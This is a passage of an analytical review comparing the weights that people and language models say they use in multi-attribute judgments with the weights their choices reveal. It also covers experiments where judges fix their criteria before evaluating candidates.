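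Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis studies*, traces the problem to statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. Suppose a judge uses five uncorrelated cues with standardised weights of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which together explain 74 percent of the variance in her judgments. With 40 cases, the standard error of each weight is between 0.08 and 0.09. A test at the usual 5 percent level would then miss the weakest cue more than three times in four, so if she correctly listed all five cues, she would usually appear to have overstated how many she uses.

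Low power can't explain all of the classic finding, though. A recruiter who assigns 40 points to a cue whose fitted share is 80 has misjudged its importance, whether or not the smaller cues reach significance.

Some people may also have no set of weights to report. Rakow and colleagues gave mental health practitioners descriptions of several decision rules and asked which resembled their own. Many chose rules in which what they looked for next depended on what they had already found, or in which a strength on one point could not make up for a weakness on another. Someone who decides in either way cannot describe it accurately by dividing 100 points among fixed cues on a questionnaire.

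Judges also stray from their own policies. The meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth covers almost 320,000 judgments across 259 tasks from 78 papers. It concerns accuracy rather than self-insight, but it also reports how closely weighted sums fit people's judgments. The correlation between judgments and fitted sums, $R_s$ in the lens model equation, averaged 0.80, so the sums accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance. The judgments correlated 0.55 with the true answers on average, while the fitted sums would have correlated 0.64.

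A formula that applied each judge's own weights consistently would, on average, have outperformed the judge. Much of the unexplained third is therefore probably inconsistency, because if the judges had been using helpful thresholds or combinations of cues, they would have outperformed their formulas. A judge could state her policy correctly and still apply it inconsistently.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that judges' weights suited the task less well when it had more than three cues. The matching index $G$ averaged 0.71 in those tasks and 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues. Most hiring decisions involve more than three cues.

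### Asking for weights and recognising a policy

If the problem lies in the judge's description, a better way of asking for it might help. Cook and Stewart (1975) compared seven ways of obtaining such descriptions. John and Edwards (1978) catalogued the methods then available, including ranking the cues, dividing points among them and comparing them in pairs.

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of numerical format makes little difference. Cash and Oppenheimer asked people both to divide 100 percent among six attributes and to rate the importance of each from 1 to 9. On average, the percentages correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from people's choices, and the ratings correlated at 0.50. When the same people repeated the task a day or two later, the figures were 0.53 and 0.52.

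In an experiment published in 1989, and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty showed people a set of policies fitted to different judges, themselves included, and asked them to pick out their own. Many could, even though the weights people state often match their fitted weights poorly.

An invented case shows how both can be true:

| | Test score | Polish | Career fit |
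|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's fitted weights | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Weights she states | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second recruiter's fitted weights | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Third recruiter's fitted weights | 10 | 20 | 70 |

Her statement puts test score 25 points too low and gives career fit more than twice its fitted weight, the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein described. But summed across the three cues, her stated weights differ from her own fitted weights by 50 points, from the second recruiter's by 80 and from the third's by 90. She can therefore find her own policy just by choosing the one closest to the weights she would state.

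To state their weights, people have to turn a sense of what matters into numbers, and they may spread the points too evenly because a very low number looks like neglect. They don't have to do this if they are asked to recognize their policy instead. Recognition also reminds them of every cue and shows them what a lopsided policy looks like, which they may accept as their own even though they would never have written it down. This fits the last of Newell and Shanks's standards, that people should have the best possible conditions for retrieving what they know.

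The test has limits of its own. Its difficulty depends on how different the other policies are, and in the example the recruiter only needs to know that test score comes first for her. But success is hard to attribute to common-sense theories about what recruiters value, since these would help her only if her own policy happened to be the most typical one on display. (Language models that researchers have fine-tuned to follow known weights allow a parallel test.)

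So in criteria-first prompting, a judge that writes its list from scratch may leave out some of what it knows. Asking it which of several sets of weights fits might produce a more accurate list than asking it for numbers.

### Newer measurements of self-insight

Cash and Oppenheimer's first experiment also shows how much inconsistency can hide. On each of two days, 239 people chose among three hypothetical homes in 14 sets, with attributes such as commute time, mortgage and lot size, and then reported the weights they believed they had used. The statistical model estimated how much each person valued each of the five levels of an attribute, using the whole sample to steady the individual estimates. If $U_j$ is the set of five values for attribute $j$, its revealed weight is

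$$w_j = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(U_j) - \min(U_j)}{\sum_i \left[\max(U_i) - \min(U_i)\right]}$$

An attribute therefore gets a large weight when moving from its worst to its best level makes a large difference to the person. The formula also works when more isn't always better, as for someone who wants a medium-sized house.

The average correlation of 0.54 between stated and revealed weights looks modest until one considers how stable each was. Stated weights on the two days correlated 0.76 on average, but revealed weights only 0.47. Two noisy measures can't correlate perfectly even when they measure the same thing. By the usual approximation, the highest correlation to expect here is

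$$\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.47} \approx 0.60$$

By that calculation, 0.54 is close to the ceiling. The calculation is rough because it treats a real overnight change of mind as noise, even though such a change could shift both a person's choices and her statement on the same day.

The instability came largely from the participants. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated what the second day's weights would have been if everyone had always chosen according to the first day's values, and the correlation between the days rose to 0.75. So people described their policies more consistently than they applied them. The weights people stated on the first day also predicted 81.5 percent of the second day's choices, nearly as many as the 83.6 percent predicted by weights fitted on the first day. Guessing would get a third right.

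This reverses the usual interpretation of a mismatch between stated and fitted weights. If people's statements are more consistent than their judgments, some of the mismatch comes from judgments that depart from a policy they know, and keeping that policy in view might reduce it. Testing this would require an experiment that varies when people state their criteria or shows them the weights fitted to their own judgments.

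Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found a much closer match. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two real films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute on a 100-point scale. Those who chose films had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence.

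The researchers allowed for three common shortcuts in their models, alone or combined, instead of assuming that everybody adds up all the attributes. Only 40 percent of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers studying such choices had assumed that everyone did, the error Rakow warned about.

Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation between stated and fitted weights for each person. They also recruited observers, who saw all the choices of one participant, reported what they thought that person's weights were, and earned more money for more accurate reports. The average correlations were:

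| Choices | Participants | Excluding those who used one attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only slightly. The observers' results directly answer Nisbett and Wilson. An observer has the same general knowledge of what people want in a home and can see every choice, so neither common-sense theories nor inference from behaviour fully explains how well participants did. Participants might still have had theories about themselves in particular. If such theories come from demographic circumstances, observers of similar age, background and so on should have done better, but Morris and colleagues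 found that they did not.

The figures of 0.80 and 0.54 are compatible because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues correlated weights across attributes within each person, so a participant scores well if she knows that size matters more to her than traffic. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people for one attribute at a time, which tests whether those who say they care most about commuting really do. If everyone puts size first and says so, that raises the first correlation but not the second. Studies of LLM judges need the same distinction, since several models could all rank the criteria correctly even if their statements didn't show how they differ from one another.

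Decision scientists had not expected such a close match. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the correlation. The average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32. Only three people guessed as high as 0.80.

People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17 percent by chance. The experts' average guess here was almost exactly right. Accuracy about weights ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of how well they understand themselves, so someone who feels insightful isn't a safer source of criteria.

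Two features of the experiment probably helped the participants. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which makes later reports easier but could also make the choices more deliberate. The questionnaire also named all nine attributes, so participants didn't have to remember the cues or discover one like the position of the stockings. A person could score 0.86 on the listed attributes and still know nothing about an influence the researchers had left out.

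### Telling an AI what one wants

Many such unlisted influences affect ratings of AI answers. Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how important seven attributes, such as factuality, creativity and safety, were to them. They then held conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message from the same person, which avoided confusing people's preferences with differences in what they had asked for.

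The ratings were associated with features the survey never mentioned, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, at least as strongly as with text measures designed to match the seven attributes. The survey answers also differed little from one attribute to another. Average importance on a 0 to 100 scale was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same number. To recover relative priorities, Chen and colleagues subtracted each person's average importance score from their individual scores and divided by the spread of those scores.

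These priorities matched what people rewarded under one way of measuring the attributes but not under another. People who cared more than others about an attribute did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on its text measure. But they did favour answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. The second result suggests that the priorities reflected what people valued, and that the text measures failed to capture what they had in mind. This evidence is limited because the perceptions describe each model's average performance and come only from answers that people had already chosen as best.

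People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict the weight they gave length. A criterion such as "be brief" may therefore correspond to a measurable cue, unlike "be helpful".

In this dataset, even accurate personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they favored some features, especially length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well.

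In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by choosing. They had 267 people choose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, with the possible payouts and their probabilities varying between lotteries. While they could still see their earlier choices, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries for them. They then made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the person's earlier choices and another received only the written instructions, and both tried to predict the new choices. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because the agents' decisions could determine their bonus payment.

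The agent given past choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71 percent of the time. The gap is statistically reliable but comes to less than half a question out of 13. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the rest did equally well with either. Just two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, although this may partly reflect how predictable most people are in such choices.

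Participants could see their earlier choices as they wrote, so forgetting them can't explain the gap. Language can express such preferences, because when Ellis and Huang had an AI write instructions in the same setting, agents that followed them predicted about as well as agents that saw the choices. The gap was also smaller when a participant's own text was closer in meaning to the AI's. The gap arose because participants had trouble putting their preferences into words, much as people in the recognition experiments knew their policies better than they could state them.

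When participants had to delegate their decisions to one of the two agents, they also picked the one that suited them better no more often than chance. GPT-5.4 gave similar overall results, but Claude was more likely than GPT to follow a person's written instructions when these implied a different answer from the person's choices.

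## Comparing what models say they weigh with what their judgments show

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people look for in a home. A model asked how much natural light matters in a condo can answer sensibly from that text, and it probably chooses condos sensibly too. Its stated and revealed weights would then match even if its answer had no connection with how it chooses. Morris and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of people by recruiting observers. With models, researchers can go further and train in preferences that nobody could guess.

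### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, or training them further on examples. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes. The researchers drew each character's five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each model trained on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, but never saw the weights.

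The models then made 50 new choices for each character. Weights fitted to these choices correlated 0.84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. To collect stated weights, the researchers showed the model a pair of options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, but told it not to give a decision. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

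The stated weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Neither model had been trained to describe its preferences.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct descriptions of 50 characters' weights and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They used the random weights, not the fitted ones, as the correct answers. The fitted weights probably leaned a little toward ordinary tastes, and a model could have improved its score just by learning to report that lean.

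The third experiment used 100 new characters and new kinds of choice, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The models were not trained to have particular preferences for these choices, so they used the ones they already assumed. Training on reports still raised the correlation between the models' descriptions and their choices, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful than those from instilled random weights, because deployed judges aren't trained that way. It is also harder to interpret, because a model can draw on common sense about things like cereal both to choose and to describe its preferences, so some of the match may have nothing to do with self-insight.

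### What the controls rule out

The model made each choice and each report in its own context window, a separate conversation in which it could not see the others. In a shared conversation, the model could have inferred its weights from earlier choices, as an outside observer might, or earlier reports could have influenced its later choices. Separate windows rule out both, so the match between reports and choices has to come from something training left in the model.

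The researchers also asked the original models the same questions, without fine-tuning. Training had not fully replaced the models' ordinary tastes, so a model might have matched the fitted weights to some degree just by describing those tastes. The original models' answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the tuned models' fitted weights, so ordinary tastes explain little of the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50.

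Results obtained without such controls can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which a Llama model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal activations. This had looked like self-knowledge, but for one set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the model. Another set of labels correlated with the meaning of the sentences, such as whether an action was wrong. When Singh and colleagues removed that correlation, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

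Singh and colleagues call the work of Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. But they note, as Plunkett and colleagues concede, that it does not establish how the models are able to describe their own preferences. Fine-tuning may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences, so the model could be recalling that description without examining how it decides.

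Whether a model's report comes from a stored description could matter even to an employer who only wants an accurate list of criteria, because the description could be out of date. If an instruction in the prompt makes the model weigh test scores more heavily than usual, it might still report its usual weights.

### Larger and newer models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment on open models, whose internals the researchers could inspect. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 characters' choices. All five learned to choose well, and the weights fitted to their choices correlated around 0.9 with the random weights. Only the largest model began to describe those weights accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up giving descriptions that correlated negatively with the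 weights, which the researchers cannot explain.

In a better-tuned run of the 32-billion-parameter model, the choices became accurate earlier in training than the reports did. After 1,000 training steps, the fitted weights correlated 0.82 with the random ones, but the stated weights correlated only 0.25 with the fitted ones. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, still without any training on reports. The 0.83 is close to a best case, because the researchers drew 15 random settings and chose among them partly by how accurate the reports were. They also tried 15 configurations of Gemma-4. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version produced both accurate choices and accurate reports, but all other runs with accurate choices gave poor reports.

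Atkinson and colleagues trained small sets of added weights and left the original network unchanged, so they could remove the additions layer by layer. In the Qwen3 model that reported accurately, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier than in the one that did not. To test whether the location mattered, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately. Its reports improved markedly. They suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use preferences only if they are stored early enough, in which case preferences stored later would be a fairly literal version of a tacit policy.

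They also asked whether accurate reports come from the same source as the choices. For 32 pairs of models, they estimated how much each added component mattered for choosing and for reporting, then took the cosine between the two sets of estimates. The cosine averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. The two groups overlap, so the measure can't be used to certify an individual model. An accurate model with a low cosine might be producing its reports through a separate mechanism.

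These models answered without reasoning first. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, even when its immediate answers had become poor. This was only one run, but it hints that a model should be allowed to reason before listing its criteria.

### Models with the preferences they already have

Most models used as judges have not been trained to use random weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B without further training. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. After choosing, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

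Freedman and Toni fitted weights to the choices on 400 problems, used them to predict choices on another 100, and worked out which attribute contributed most to each predicted choice. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute, so the comparison concerns the reasons for individual choices. A model could fail this comparison on close cases and still rank its priorities correctly overall.

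The fitted weights predicted 80.4 percent of the new choices, and the attribute the model named was the one that contributed most 61.0 percent of the time. A model that picked at random among the attributes favouring the predicted choice would be right at least a third of the time, because at most three of the four attributes can favour the same option.

The 61 percent understates the match for another reason. In about a fifth of cases, the model chose the option that the regression did not predict. The top contributor in those cases favours the rejected option, so a model explaining its choice is unlikely to name it. If models never named it in those cases, they named it in about 76 percent of the others (61.0 divided by 80.4).

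Freedman and Toni avoided this problem in a second analysis by identifying the attribute that most favoured the option the model had chosen. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the model named a different attribute 42 percent of the time. Where they were furthest apart, this fell to 11 percent. Much of the disagreement therefore occurs in near-ties, where the regression could easily have the order wrong, but some remains where the regression clearly separates the top two attributes.

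The researchers took 314 cases where the regression and the model's stated reason pointed to different attributes, and removed one attribute at a time to see which was right. Removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice 59 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the one the model had named. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since repeated answers to the same problem, with the options and attributes reordered, agreed only about 73 percent of the time. Still, the regression was clearly better at predicting which removal would change the choice.

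Asking the models in a separate conversation made little difference overall. When they scored how decisive each attribute was but made no choice, the attribute they scored highest matched the fitted one 61.3 percent of the time.

Reasoning seemed to help. For the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3, the attribute the model named after choosing matched the fitted one more often with reasoning on, in all three themes. The largest gain was for GPT-5-nano on policies, from 55 to 75 percent. Ministral got worse, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict. Reasoning may have given the models a better view of their own priorities, or a model that writes "effectiveness matters most" while reasoning may then choose by effectiveness, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

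### Principles and justifications instead of weights

Some studies that are often read as comparisons of stated and revealed preferences never ask models for weights. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse or reject a general principle, wording each question ten ways. They then gave the models concrete scenarios in which one option followed the principle. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed the principle and how often its choices followed it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 23 principles, the difference averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84 percent of the general questions.

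It is hard to say how much of this is inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would kill two people to spare five, it kept the car on course. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the principle, but agreeing to sacrifice one life for five does not commit the model to sacrificing two. A stated weight, such as the largest number of deaths from swerving that the model would accept to prevent five, would have settled the question.

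In another case, the model was asked whether *people* put looks before money when choosing partners. It said yes, then picked the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. The first answer is a belief about people in general, not a preference, so Kate's choice barely contradicts it. The switch from Peter to Kate is stronger evidence of a mismatch, because the model explained it by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

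The freelancer study by Hoffmann and colleagues measured only revealed weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each candidate a score out of ten and then a justification of at most two sentences. Candidates with too little experience scored 2.25 points lower than an ideal candidate, those with no history on the platform scored 1.2 lower, and those with quite different skills scored 0.7 lower. A preference for part-time work lowered the score by a statistically insignificant 0.09 points, and one justification described schedules as something to adjust in negotiation. That remark fits the small weight, but Hoffmann and colleagues used such remarks to interpret the weights and did not measure how often the justifications matched them.

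Their results do show how hard it would be to judge whether a stated list of criteria is accurate. When Gemini ranked three candidates instead of scoring one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute. Experience and reputation lost weight, while names and education gained some. A list that was accurate for scoring would therefore have been wrong for ranking. Price is also hard to describe with a single weight, because rates above and below the client's budget both lowered the score. An applicant could not tell from "Daily rate: 10 points out of 100" whether to raise or lower their rate.

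### How models compare with people

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models come close to the best figure for people, about 0.80. The figures describe rather different tasks, however:

| Who stated the weights | What the correlation compares | When they stated them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (Morris and colleagues) | One person's nine weights at a time | After 100 choices | 0.80 |
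| People choosing homes (Cash and Oppenheimer) | One attribute at a time, across people | After 14 choices | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o (Plunkett and colleagues) | Weights from all characters together | In separate conversations | 0.54, then 0.74 after training on reports |
| Qwen3-32B, best run (Atkinson and colleagues) | One character's five weights at a time | In separate conversations | 0.83 |

The task was harder for the models in one respect, because they could not see any of their past choices, whereas people had just finished making theirs. It was easier in other respects. The researchers had taught the models a plain weighted sum, so the models had no shortcuts to misreport. The researchers also averaged several of the models' answers for each character and gave the models 50 examples of correct reports, which people did not get.

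Direction also matters. The models' weights ran from −100 to 100, and a model can score well by knowing only whether a character likes or dislikes each attribute. Suppose it reports the same strength every time and gets the direction right with probability $p$, whatever the size of the weight. If the true weights are spread evenly over the range, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}(2p - 1)$$

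Stating every direction correctly would produce a correlation of 0.87, even without any information about relative importance. Getting 81 percent of directions right would produce 0.54, and 93 percent about 0.74. The real models' stated weights may well reflect more than direction, but the correlation can't establish that. Cash and Oppenheimer's percentages measured importance without direction, so their participants could not benefit from getting directions right. Criteria lists are also mostly about importance, since most employers already know that high test scores are good.

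### What a match leaves open

Criteria-first prompting puts the stated criteria and the choice in the same conversation, which the more careful of these studies avoid. Gu and colleagues advise starting a new chat for every question, because a model that has just endorsed a principle tends to stick to it in the scenarios that follow. They give no figures for this, but if they are right, the influence they excluded is the one people want when they ask for criteria first.

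Suppose three hiring models all state that test score and polish count 75 and 25. In this invented example, the gap is the number of points by which the stated weight on test score differs from the revealed one:

| | Revealed weights without a list | Revealed weights after writing the list | Gap, separate conversations | Gap, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75, 25 | 75, 25 | 0 | 0 |
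| Model B | 50, 50 | 74, 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Model C | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 25 | 25 |

When the models list their criteria and make judgments in the same conversation, A and B appear to have almost equal self-insight. But B had misdescribed its policy, and the list then changed the policy to fit. When the criteria and judgments come from separate conversations, B and C appear equally bad at describing themselves. An employer would still have reason to ask B for its criteria first, since listing them moves its weights almost all the way to what it stated.

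Because the correlation of 0.54 comes from separate conversations, it doesn't show whether an employer should ask for a list of criteria first. It does suggest that GPT-4o's statements and choices differ enough that a list could change the choices. The models that Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned would be well suited to testing this, because the weight each model gives to each factor is known and the models describe those weights imperfectly. A researcher could have them write the description before choosing and see whether the choices move toward it.

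## Experiments in which people state or fix their criteria first

Psychologists have already run experiments on people that resemble the one just proposed for models, in which a judge describes its weights before choosing. In some, evaluators settled on hiring criteria before they learned who the applicant was, which mostly reduced bias. In others, people explained their tastes before picking something to keep, and they mostly chose worse. Almost none of these experiments estimated how much weight people gave each cue, so any change in the weights has to be inferred from the measured choices, ratings and errors.

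### Criteria chosen after seeing the candidates

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which candidates' gender or race influenced decisions. Participants justified their choices by inflating the value of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them use gender or race while appearing unbiased, even to themselves. The studies covered favouritism towards people's own group and towards other groups. They concern people's choices and the value they claimed to place on qualifications, and that claimed value is closer to a stated weight than a revealed one.

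Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen described a similar shift in 2005, in experiments where one of the jobs was police chief. According to *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, an applicant's gender did not change evaluators' impressions of the applicant's toughness or communication skills, but it did change which quality they said the job required, in a way that favoured men.

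An invented case shows how this carries a bias. An evaluator who prefers men compares a man and a woman, one of whom has more street experience and the other more education:

| | Criterion chosen after seeing them | Hired | Criterion fixed beforehand | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man has the experience, woman the education | Experience | Man | Experience | Man |
| Man has the education, woman the experience | Education | Man | Experience | Woman |

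Each explanation for hiring the man is reasonable on its own, and across the two cases the evaluator seems to value experience and education equally. But the man gets the job even when the qualifications are swapped, so they carry no weight in the decision, which depends entirely on gender. No one could detect this from a single explanation. An evaluator who fixes a criterion beforehand can't change it to suit the favoured applicant.

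Fixing criteria early prevents only this one form of bias. The evaluator could still choose a criterion that she expects more men to meet, see the same street experience as less substantial in a woman, or ignore her criterion when she makes her decision.

To test a remedy for gender discrimination, Uhlmann and Cohen had some evaluators commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) reports that this eliminated the discrimination. The finding is about hiring judgments and doesn't include estimates of how much weight evaluators gave each qualification.

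### The bias that did not replicate

Tierney and colleagues, who included Uhlmann, later reran the experiment that had shown the shift in criteria, combining it with material from a 2007 study. The original studies had small samples, and the new one was large enough to detect much weaker effects. In the new study, male evaluators slightly favoured women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference (0.02). Gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Of 194 researchers who had forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

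People who had taken part in similar studies, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, tended to favour the female applicants. Some of them may have recognised the experiment and avoided looking sexist.

The replication weakens the commitment result only indirectly. It did not repeat the commitment experiment, but it found no overall bias, and committing to criteria can only remove a bias that exists. The replication does support a narrower version of the idea that people adjust criteria to fit a candidate. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective still adjusted their criteria to the applicant's gender, but they favoured women, whereas those in the original study favoured men. This subgroup result deserves less confidence than the overall null.

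### Committing before the results are known

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) gives better evidence on timing, though for a different kind of judgment. People reported their predictions of how they would do on a hard anagram task, either before or after doing it. Predictions reported beforehand were further from actual performance, and the people who made them changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Someone who reports a prediction afterwards can unknowingly move it towards the result, and then has little to learn from that result.

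The last of Ebersole's experiments applied this to criteria. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies comparing day care with care at home. Some studies assigned children at random, and others matched them statistically. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before they learned what each study had found.

Ebersole found that participants who had not committed in advance rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, Ebersole found no relation between prior beliefs and ratings of the evidence, and these participants also updated their beliefs more. The sample was large, and Ebersole preregistered the prediction (recorded it in advance). A rating of a study's method expresses how much the study should count, so these ratings come closer to measuring weights than the hiring experiments do, although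 they are still weights that people state.

It is less obvious that the change is an improvement. Tierney and colleagues point out that judging evidence in light of prior beliefs is arguably rational. If a thermometer reads 60 degrees Celsius in a living room, the sensible conclusion is that it is broken, even for someone who called it reliable a minute earlier. Fixing criteria in advance prevents people from making excuses, but it can also prevent this kind of correction.

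The same experiment tried to replicate an earlier finding that parents' hopes override their beliefs. In the 2011 study, people who thought home care was better but planned to use day care favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. In the new, larger sample, their beliefs predicted their ratings and their hopes did not. Committing to criteria had no effect on wishful thinking in this experiment because participants showed none.

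### Thirty attempts to reduce one bias

Roy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a task that reliably produces a bias. Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an academic honour society, each with a photo and four qualifications: science grades, humanities grades, an interview score and recommendation letters. The better half of the applicants had qualifications totalling 14 points, and the other half 13, when each qualification was converted to a scale with a maximum of 4. The people in the photos varied in attractiveness, which was irrelevant to the correct decision.

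Researchers from around the world submitted 30 interventions, several inspired by the 2005 commitment experiment. The first round had 11,196 volunteers after exclusions. A second round retested ten of the interventions on 4,446 paid participants, and an eleventh was retested on a separate sample of 811.

The analysis separates how well people distinguish good applicants from weaker ones from how strict they are. Let $H$ be the share of better applicants that a participant accepts, $F$ the share of weaker applicants, and $z$ the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then sensitivity $d'$ and strictness $c$ are

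$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Bias is the strictness applied to less attractive applicants minus the strictness applied to more attractive ones. As in the lens model equation, a gain in sensitivity could come from better weights or greater consistency.

Dividing the bias by $d'$ gets around part of this problem. Both are in units of the participant's random variation, which cancels out. Since the better applicants lead by exactly one point, the result is the number of qualification points that good looks are worth, in other words the relative weight of the irrelevant cue:

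$$\text{worth of good looks} = \frac{c_{\text{less attractive}} - c_{\text{more attractive}}}{d'}$$

Applied to group averages, this gives a rough estimate. In each cell, the first number is from the first round and the second from the second:

| Condition | Sensitivity | Bias | Worth of good looks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95, 1.02 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.12 |
| Supplied rule: pass two of three cut-offs | 1.83, 1.87 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.01 |
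| Supplied rule: above average overall | 1.67, 1.62 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.01 |
| Supplied rule: two cut-offs, with an exception for near misses | 0.84, 0.79 | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Own rule, after estimating the averages | 0.94, 1.04 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Own thresholds, given the range of scores | 1.02, 0.96 | 0.04, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Own rule, using one qualification | 0.96, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.03, 0.07 |
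| Practice with feedback, no rule | 1.03, 1.11 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 |

Each bias figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so small differences between rows mean little. The two most successful rules had effects far larger than that. They cut the relative weight of good looks by at least four-fifths, which is a change in weighting and not just a gain in consistency.

The two-of-three rule was to accept anyone who met at least two of three conditions: science grades above 3.3, excellent letters and an interview score above 80. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 79.5 percent in the first round and from 67.8 to 80.3 in the second. The rule leaves out humanities grades, although these counted as much as any other cue towards the correct answer. Participants still did better with the rule than with their own judgment of all four cues, probably because they could apply it the same way 64 times.

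A rule that is hard to apply can make people's decisions less accurate. In one intervention, participants were told to accept applicants with science grades above 3.5 and interview scores above 75, and to accept those "reasonably close" to these cutoffs if their humanities grades were high enough. Roy and colleagues calculated that someone who followed this rule consistently, with a plausible reading of "close", would be right 70.3 percent of the time. Participants given the rule were right about 65 percent of the time, less often than those given no rule.

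### Criteria that people wrote themselves

Participants who wrote their own rules did not become more accurate. In the most successful version, they estimated the average of each qualification and then completed the sentence "I will only accept candidates if…". This reliably reduced bias in both rounds but did not change sensitivity. One participant required a grade average above 3.5 in one subject and above 3.1 in the other, letters that were at least good, and an interview score above 77. Even if applied perfectly, that rule would have produced 67.2 percent correct answers, about what people achieved without any rule.

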